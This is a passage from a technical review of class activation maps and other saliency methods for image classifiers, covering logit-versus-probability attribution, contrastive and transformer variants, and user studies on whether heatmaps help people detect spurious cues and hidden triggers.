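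$$1\cdot A^1+2\cdot A^2=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;0\cdot A^1+2\cdot A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

Both logits fall from 2 to 1, so each class still has a probability of 1/2. The two classifiers also give the same probabilities for all other images, because the difference between the logits never changes, but half of the evidence for "boat" has disappeared from the map.

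*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19. In the altered network, heatmaps based on logits highlighted the upper left corner regardless of the class, while heatmaps based on probabilities did not change. The same problem affects tests that remove pixels and measure the logit, so Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the probability or the accuracy instead.

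An obvious solution is to explain the probability. Its derivative can be written as

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=P_c(1-P_c)\,\frac{\partial}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big(S_c-\log\sum_{c'\ne c}\exp S_{c'}\Big)$$

The expression in brackets compares the class with all its rivals and gives the most weight to the strongest rival. Adding the same function to every logit does not change the result. The factor in front is the same for every cell, so rescaling the map removes it. This factor can still cause a problem when the classifier is very confident, because a computer may round $P_c$ to 1, which makes every derivative zero.

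*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that CAM methods tended to do better when they explained probabilities, whereas methods that integrate gradients did better with logits.

### Comparing a class with its rivals

Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, kept Grad-CAM's formula but applied it to the difference between the class logit and a summary of the other logits. They tried three summaries: the mean, the maximum and a smooth version of the maximum,

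$$\log\Big(\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c'\neq c}\exp S_{c'}\Big),$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. The smooth version differs from the logarithm in the probability formula only by a constant, so its map is the same as that of Grad-CAM applied to the probability, apart from rounding. It is a numerically safer way to compute a map that was already available.

Piland and colleagues recommend the mean. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs and four ordinary networks, maps made with the mean were almost identical to Grad-CAM's, with a mean squared difference below 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. On ResNet-50, the difference was 0.066 for the smooth maximum and 0.086 for the maximum. They present the mean's close match to Grad-CAM as an advantage because users can switch methods without changing their results.

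The match probably follows from how networks learn. The standard training loss pushes the correct class's logit up by exactly as much as it pushes the others down in total. With plain gradient descent, the average of the final layer's class weights therefore stays at its small starting value, and the mean logit hardly depends on the image. Subtracting the mean logit protects the map when the same function has been added to every logit, but it changes little in an untampered network. With 1,000 classes, it also does little to distinguish the class from close rivals, since the strongest rival counts for only 1/999 of the mean.

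The protection worked on some networks fine-tuned to corrupt the maps. On ResNet-50, this fine-tuning changed the maps based on the mean much less than Grad-CAM's (0.057 against 0.232), but on ConvNeXt-Tiny it changed both about equally (0.115 against 0.111).

Finer-CAM, also from 2025, makes the comparison more specific by explaining $S_c-\gamma S_d$, where $d$ is a class similar to $c$ and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. Suppose one channel detects a bird's body and has a weight of 3 for two species, while another detects a red patch and has a weight of 1 for the first species and 0 for the second. An ordinary CAM for the first species mostly shows the body. With $\gamma=1$, the body cancels and only the patch is left. With $\gamma=0.5$, the weights are 1.5 and 1, so both are visible. A function added to every logit cancels completely only at $\gamma=1$.

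A contrastive map has to be read together with its rival class. The bird's body is missing from its map because it does not separate the two species, though the network may need it to tell either species from an aeroplane. If both classes rely on the same background, the map could fail to show that the classifier uses it.

A paper at the 2025 British Machine Vision Conference removes the comparison between classes instead. It adds a second output layer that gives each class its own yes-or-no probability through a sigmoid function:

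$$P_c=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-S_c)}$$

Each logit now determines a probability by itself, so adding a function to all of them would change the output. The original layer still makes the classifications, and the new one supplies the maps. But the new layer has its own weights, so it could learn to rely on the sail while the original relies on the water. The map would then show the sail and hide the original classifier's mistake.

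Xingjian Li and colleagues' DiffCAM, from the same year, compares the features of an image with those of a set of reference images and highlights the regions that make the image different. It does not use an output layer, so it works with models that produce features but no class scores. The highlighted regions depend on the references. A photograph of a boat on a lake would differ from pictures of empty lakes mainly in the boat, and from pictures of boats in dry docks mainly in the water. Neither result shows whether a particular classifier relies on the boat or the water.

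### Do Shapley values give CAM a firmer basis?

Cai's 2025 paper applies Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order of switching features on, to the cells of the feature maps. Trying every order is impossible for a real network, so it uses an approximation based on first and second derivatives. With absent cells set to zero, the share of activation $A_i$ is

$$\phi_i\approx A_i\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_i}-\frac12\sum_j\frac{\partial^2S_c}{\partial A_i\,\partial A_j}A_j\Big)$$

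HiResCAM uses the first term. The second corrects for cells whose effects on the score depend on each other. Suppose the score is the product of two activations, 2 and 1. Multiplying each activation by its derivative gives 2 for both, a total of 4, which is twice the score. The correction subtracts 1 from each, so the shares add up to the score.

If the score is a weighted sum of the cells, the second derivatives are zero and the Shapley values equal the HiResCAM values before the ReLU. This justifies HiResCAM in the networks where its guarantee already holds, but it doesn't justify averaging over a channel. In the opening example, the Shapley values are 3 and −1, which no single channel weight can reproduce.

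For most other convolutional networks, the correction has less effect than one would expect from the formula. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the second derivatives of its logits are zero almost everywhere, even when later layers combine cells in complicated ways. For example, if the logit is $\min(A_{11},1)$ and $A_{11}=3$, the approximation gives 0, while the exact Shapley value is 1. The correction can make a difference when the score being explained is a probability, because softmax is curved, or when the network uses smooth activation functions.

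The theory also assumes that an activation of zero means a feature is absent, which is only one possible baseline. Shapley values give a clear rule for dividing a score, but the approximation and the baseline limit the map's quality, and the map still assigns credit to cells instead of pixels.

### What changes in vision transformers

A vision transformer represents each patch of the image, typically one of 14 × 14, by a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, attention lets each token collect information from all the others:

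$$z_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j,\qquad \sum_j a_{ij}=1$$

Here $v_j$ is the information from token $j$, and $a_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s attention that goes to token $j$. The layer adds the result to the old token. Information can cross the whole image in one such layer, whereas in a convolutional network it spreads gradually from neighbour to neighbour.

Treating tokens as the cells of a feature map is therefore riskier. In 2023, Timothée Darcet and colleagues found that large transformers use some tokens in plain background areas to store information about the whole image. A CAM that highlights such a token would mark a patch of background, such as empty sky, even though the token's information came from elsewhere in the image.

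Many transformers classify an image using an extra class token that belongs to no patch. The patch tokens output by the last layer don't affect this class token, so the class score's gradient with respect to them is zero and Grad-CAM produces a blank map. Grad-CAM has to use the patch tokens from before the last attention step.

Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema introduced in 2020, follows the information backwards through the layers. It averages the attention shares of a layer's parallel attention units, called heads, into one matrix $A^{(l)}$, mixes it equally with the identity matrix $I$ to account for the old token, and multiplies the layers together:

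$$R=\tilde A^{(L)}\cdots\tilde A^{(2)}\tilde A^{(1)},\qquad \tilde A^{(l)}=\tfrac12\big(A^{(l)}+I\big)$$

Suppose there are two patches, and each attends only to the other in the first layer and only to itself in the second. Based on the last layer's attention, the first token would seem to depend on the first patch alone. Rollout gives each patch a weight of 1/2, because half of that token's content came from the second patch.

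Rollout produces the same map for every class, and it treats attention as influence even when later layers don't use the information a token collected. Repeated multiplication can also blur the map. If every token attended equally to all the others in each of 12 layers, the part of the matrix that distinguishes one token from another would halve at each layer, leaving 1/4,096 of its original size.

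In 2021, Hila Chefer and colleagues introduced a method whose map depends on the class. It uses a version of LRP to assign relevance to each attention weight, multiplies that relevance by the derivative of the class score with respect to the weight, and removes negative products before averaging over heads. A weight with a relevance of 0.6 and a derivative of −1 contributes nothing, while one with a relevance of 0.1 and a derivative of 2 contributes 0.2. The method then adds the identity matrix and multiplies the layers' matrices together, much as rollout does. Removing negative products hides evidence against the class, as Grad-CAM's ReLU does, but it happens in every layer and head, before positive and negative effects can offset each other.

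LeGrad, which Walid Bousselham and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids multiplying layers. For each layer, it computes a class score from that layer's tokens and takes the derivative of the score with respect to the attention shares. It keeps the positive derivatives, averages them into a map, and averages the maps from all the layers. This prevents the gradual loss of detail, but the map can still miss evidence when the score is saturated.

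The available comparisons do not consistently favour transformer-specific methods. Attention rollout beat Grad-CAM on the average drop metric in the Opti-CAM team's tests, but in the breast MRI study Grad-CAM did about as well as a gradient-based version of rollout. HiResCAM came last among the class-specific methods in the MRI study. Its proof does not apply to tokens that pass through further attention layers, and Grad-CAM's averaging of the derivatives may even help by reducing their noise.

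## Whether saliency maps help people find a model's errors, 2017–2026

A map can be imprecise about individual pixels and still help someone notice that a classifier relies on the wrong evidence. The best-known example is the Fisher vector model that recognised horses by a copyright tag. The tags appeared throughout the horse photographs, so the problem didn't show in the model's accuracy. It showed in the LRP heatmaps, which were brightest in the lower left corner, where the tag was. Nobody had noticed the pattern before, and few people would look through all 9,963 photographs in the collection to find it.

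Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the finding by editing the photographs. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, the Fisher vector model's evidence for "horse" became much weaker, while the neural network's output hardly changed. The Fisher vector model also classified a sports car as a horse when they added the tag to its photograph. Together, these results establish that the model relied on the tag, without depending on LRP heatmaps.

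### Sorting heatmaps into groups

Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the search with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). The program computes an LRP map for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to the same small size and groups similar ones by spectral clustering. This technique starts from a matrix $W$ that contains the similarity of every pair of maps. In its simplest version, it then computes the eigenvalues of

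$$L=D-W,$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding the sum of each row of $W$. The number of eigenvalues close to zero indicates the number of distinct groups.

Suppose two maps highlight a rider and two highlight a corner. The similarity is 1 within each pair and 0.1 between maps from different pairs. The eigenvalues of the similarity graph's Laplacian are 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2, and the large gap between the second and third suggests two groups. A person then needs to look at only a few maps from each group.

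SpRAy found four groups of maps for the horse photographs. In one group, the maps marked the horse and rider, and in another, they marked hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The maps in the other two groups marked the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The same procedure showed that the neural network used padding to recognise aeroplanes, and changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

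Someone still has to recognise that a group looks suspicious, and a cue that appears in a different place in every image might not form a clear group. These discoveries also don't show how many faults the maps missed. Controlled studies with deliberately faulty models can measure this better.

### Faulty dog classifiers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company selling animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and one of three kinds of map. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings for three of the models were:

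| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People firmly rejected the model trained with wrong labels, but mainly because its predictions were wrong. They also relied on the predictions to reject a model whose top layer had random weights and one tested on unfamiliar breeds. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because many people can recognise dog breeds. Participants without expertise in the task could not check the predictions so easily.

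The model that relied on the background is the more relevant test. Most participants said that its maps did not highlight what they expected, but their ratings varied widely and some still recommended it. The researchers conclude that people fail to identify defective models from the maps. This is somewhat harsh, since with gradient and SmoothGrad maps the median rating was two points lower for this model than for the sound one. With integrated gradients, the two medians were the same.

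In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a network on birds in front of a sky and dogs in front of a bamboo forest. It classified the backgrounds alone with 97 per cent accuracy, and the maps from the methods they tested put weight on the background, so the maps themselves were not the main obstacle to finding this kind of error. Wrong training labels were harder to detect from maps. For a mislabelled training image, a network trained on the wrong label and one trained on the right label produced maps with a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.73 to 0.99, so an inspector would have seen little difference.

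### Confirming a suspected cue or discovering an unknown one

Someone who already suspects that a model relies on a copyright tag can look for the tag in a saliency map, but someone without that suspicion must first notice that something is wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the two situations separately in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to sort hand X-rays by bone age, grade knee X-rays or recognise dog breeds, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

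To confirm that a network used the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If $\hat c(x)$ is the predicted class, $x^{+}$ is the image with the cue and $j$ is the class linked to it, the network's spurious score is

$$\Pr\big[\hat c(x^{+})=j\;\big|\;\hat c(x)\neq j\big].$$

If adding a tag to 100 such images changes 90 predictions to the linked class, the score is 0.9. They called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85 and normal if the scores for all cues and classes were below 0.1.

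When the tag was present, gradient maps of the spurious bone-age network resembled a map marking only the tag, with an SSIM of 0.65, and guided backpropagation maps scored 0.81. But the maps can also highlight a tag that the network ignores. For the normal bone-age network, which ignored the tag, the scores were still 0.56 for gradient maps and 0.61 for guided backpropagation. With dog breeds, gradient maps of the normal network matched the tag slightly better than those of the spurious one (0.76 against 0.71).

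A map can mark the tag only if at least one of the inspected images contains it. Otherwise, the user would have to infer the fault from some other oddity, usually without a fault-free copy of the network for comparison. A blurred background was difficult to detect even when it was known, because it has no distinctive object for a map to highlight. The same problem could arise with the hip-fracture classifier that Adebayo and colleagues mention, which relied on the type of scanner.

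Their human study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They randomly told some of them about possible spurious cues and left the others uninformed. Besides SmoothGrad, the study included TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines, and a method that shows the most influential training images. A control group saw only predictions. The median recommendations, again from 1 to 5, were:

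| What participants saw | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

SmoothGrad lowered the rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3 whether or not participants had been told about the cues, but the difference was statistically significant only for those who had not. A rating of 3 is neutral, so the maps made people less confident in the model without leading them to reject it. Only participants who had been told about the cues and were given TCAV rejected it. TCAV requires the user to name the concept beforehand, so it is suited to confirming a suspicion.

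Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise anyone who suspects a visible cue to compute maps on images that contain it, for the class it is supposed to favour. For the tag in the horse photographs, that means computing a map for "horse" on a tagged image. Because the maps can give false alarms, it is also wise to test the network by adding or removing the tag, which is how the researchers decided which of their own networks relied on a spurious cue.

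### What the maps contain and what people notice

People may fail to discover unknown cues because the maps contain no trace of them or because people cannot see the trace. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue for the second explanation. For each of several cues, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks on images of simple shapes. They then trained another classifier on heatmaps from 70 networks of each kind to tell which kind had produced a map, and tested it on heatmaps from the remaining 30 of each, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

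The detector was right for 79.9 per cent of heatmaps when the cue was a small square and 83.1 per cent when it was a stripe. For images of the linked class without the cue, its accuracy was 83.7 and 90.1 per cent, respectively. The heatmaps therefore contained information about a fault that the images did not show. But someone inspecting a single classifier cannot easily use this information, because the detector had learned from many networks with exactly the same known fault.

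Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity measures in the 2022 study. In their test, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for resemblance to the correct map, and perfect heatmaps scored 1.000. But Adebayo and colleagues found almost no similarity between random images, so the two teams probably scaled their maps differently. If the values in two maps are tiny compared with the constant $\kappa$ in SSIM, the maps get a high similarity score whatever their pattern. The criticism may therefore not apply to the 2022 similarity scores, and it does not affect the human study.

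In 2023, Stephen Casper and colleagues built a benchmark for finding hidden faults in image classifiers. They implanted 12 triggers in an ImageNet classifier, each of which caused it to predict a chosen wrong class whenever the trigger appeared. The triggers were small patches, changes of visual style and natural objects. They tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained a trigger, and the methods still often failed to identify it. In practice, the owner of a tampered classifier may have no images with the trigger. For that situation, Casper and colleagues studied methods that generate new images from the network, and tested whether people could recognise the triggers in them.

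### Deciding whether a prediction is right

People also use maps to decide whether to accept a single prediction. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies on this question, each with 50 participants. Some used photographs of 200 bird species, which most participants could not identify themselves, and others used ImageNet. In the main tests, the researchers did not name the predicted classes, so that people had to rely on the explanations.

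In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps for bird images, they accepted 72.4 per cent of the correct predictions and 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones. If half the predictions were wrong, they would have judged 52.6 per cent correctly, hardly better than guessing. On ImageNet, they accepted 70.8 per cent of the correct predictions and 55.2 per cent of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to read an explanation as support for the answer it accompanies.

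A second task reduced this bias by showing the maps for four possible classes side by side. When the classifier had been right, participants using Grad-CAM chose the correct bird in 71.2 per cent of cases. When it had been wrong, which is when a user most needs to correct it, they chose correctly in only 26.4 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. On ImageNet, the figures were 51.2 per cent when the classifier was right and 30.0 per cent when it was wrong.

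The participants still valued explanations. Before giving them up, they wanted a model that was, on average, 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk ones. The researchers found almost no relationship between how well a Grad-CAM map located the object and how confident people were in the prediction. People also rated models by their maps in Grad-CAM's original trust study, but they saw only correct predictions, so the study could not have revealed this problem.

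### Learning to predict the classifier

A person who understands a classifier should be able to predict its output for new images. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether maps help people do this, using 1,150 participants. During training, people saw images, the classifier's predictions and one kind of map. They then predicted the classifier's answers for new images without maps, so the maps could not give away the answer. One control group trained without maps, and another saw maps of what attracts the human eye, which contain no information about the classifier.

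The study used three tasks. In the first, a classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. The second involved classifying leaves, which is hard for people without training. The third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier had got wrong. Averaged over three sessions, people's accuracy in predicting the classifier, in per cent, was:

| Training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
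|---|---|---|---|
| No maps | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Maps of what attracts the eye | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

The improvement with Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves is the strongest controlled evidence here that maps can help people discover a shortcut. The model repeatedly used a visible cue that was separate from the animal, so a map that highlighted the background was enough to suggest the rule. All the methods also helped with the leaves. The comparison with maps of what attracts the eye shows that not just any highlighted image would have had the same effect.

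On ImageNet, none of the methods clearly helped, and people trained with Grad-CAM did worse than those without maps. One possible reason is that a map shows which part of an animal the network used but not how it used it, and the network can use the same part whether it gets the species right or wrong. Each condition had only about 30 participants, so small differences in the table mean little.

Colin and colleagues also found that none of the faithfulness scores they examined predicted when a map would be useful to people. The maps' complexity was a better guide to when they would fail. A method can therefore score best on a deletion or insertion test and still produce maps that people cannot learn from.

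Other user studies also had mixed results. In 2020, Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues found that LRP maps helped people understand a classifier better but were of limited help in predicting its output on new images. Giang Nguyen and colleagues reported in 2021 that heatmaps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

### Heatmaps in medicine

In 2022, Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared heatmaps for chest X-rays with radiologists' outlines of the abnormal areas, covering seven saliency methods, several network architectures and ten findings. They measured how well each map overlapped the outlines and whether its brightest point fell inside them. They also had a separate group of radiologists mark the images to see how much agreement to expect. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but all of them located the abnormalities significantly less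 well than the radiologists did.

Overlap could be poor because the map is too coarse. A small nodule may fit inside a single cell of the network's last layer, and enlarging that cell produces a blob much larger than the nodule. The model could also be relying on the wrong feature. If a classifier recognises a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors insert to treat it, a faithful map marks the drain and misses the area that the radiologist outlined. Even a sound classifier may need only part of an abnormal area, so a faithful map may not cover the whole outline.

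Two results suggest that both the map and the model contribute to the mismatch between Grad-CAM and the radiologists. The gap was widest for small findings with complicated shapes, as expected from a coarse map. Grad-CAM also located findings better when the model was more confident, which suggests that some failures came from the model. To find out which cause applies to a particular image, one could hide first the drain and then the abnormal lung tissue, and see which change affects the prediction. The comparison with radiologists' outlines cannot settle this, but it does show that a doctor should not treat the bright area as an outline of the disease.

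Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, reviewed more than 100 studies of models that analyse microscope images of tissue and found that researchers mostly judge heatmaps by eye. Innani and colleagues consider this useful for exploring and debugging a model, such as checking whether it responds to pen marks or tissue folds, but insufficient for clinical use or regulatory approval. A heatmap can look plausible whether the model relies on a valid reason or a coincidence in the data.

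They recommend altering the tissue that the map highlights and measuring how the prediction changes. The alteration should look realistic, such as a blur or a fill copied from neighbouring tissue, because a black square does not resemble any tissue. They also want developers to compare the maps with regions marked by experts, repeat the tests on images from other hospitals and scanners, and report at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based method. Only a few of the studies they reviewed combined tests of causal influence, medical concepts and consistency between hospitals.

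According to the review, the evidence is stronger when two such methods agree, and a pathologist has reason to look more closely when they disagree. But the two methods can agree and still both miss a cue spread over the whole image, such as the colour of a stain.

Doctors also disagree about whether explanations are necessary. Innani and colleagues describe a panel of 37 experts who classed reliable reference labels, accuracy and performance on new data as essential for AI tests in cancer care, but explanations only as recommended. On this view, a tool that has succeeded in clinical trials can be acceptable without an explanation of each prediction. Innani and colleagues take a middle position and want stronger evidence from explanations when a decision is riskier.

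Recent human studies have done little to settle whether saliency maps help people find a model's errors. In the 2026 study of adversarially trained networks, 65 participants rated the smoothed maps as more trustworthy, but the study did not test whether they caught more errors. Higher trust is not clearly an advantage, because participants in HIVE trusted maps for wrong predictions almost as much as maps for correct ones. Innani and colleagues write that the field still needs studies of how pathologists use explanations in their daily work.

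### Interpretable models instead of explanations

In 2019, Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions people should build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. She reasoned that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be equivalent to it, making the original unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and users may not know which. She also objected that a saliency map shows which part of an image a network uses but not how the network uses it. Her example was a photograph of a husky whose maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost the same.

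Rudin disputes the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. For images, she and her colleagues developed ProtoPNet, which compares parts of a photograph with small patches from the training images, called prototypes, and bases its score on the similarities. The explanation is part of the computation, so its faithfulness is largely not in doubt, but people may still be unable to use it.

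HIVE included ProtoPNet and two other models with built-in explanations. In the bird task, participants accepted 53.6 per cent of wrong predictions with ProtoPNet and 67.2 per cent with Grad-CAM. But when they had to choose among four classes for birds the model had classified correctly, they were right 71.2 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM, 54.5 per cent with ProtoPNet and 33.8 per cent with ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. People's judgements of how similar two patches looked had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's similarity scores (0.06).

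The comparison is not entirely fair to these models, because Kim and colleagues had to simplify the models' explanations for the participants. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the strength of each match and asked for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, on which people often differ. The paper proposes its own evaluation method.

Models with built-in concepts can also make errors easier to correct. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes six sessions in which computer science graduate students marked a model's concepts as spurious, as a first step towards removing them. A heatmap has no list of concepts to mark. Six sessions with volunteers are too few to establish how well this works in general, and the students did not use saliency maps for comparison.

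Rudin's argument is most persuasive when someone is still choosing which model to build. It is less helpful to a hospital that already uses or has bought an opaque classifier, where an incomplete explanation can still suggest a useful experiment. The horse heatmaps revealed the tag without describing the whole model, and cutting the tag out was enough to test whether the classifier relied on it. The hospital could do the same with a suspicious label on an X-ray, but normal-looking maps would not show that the classifier had no hidden faults.
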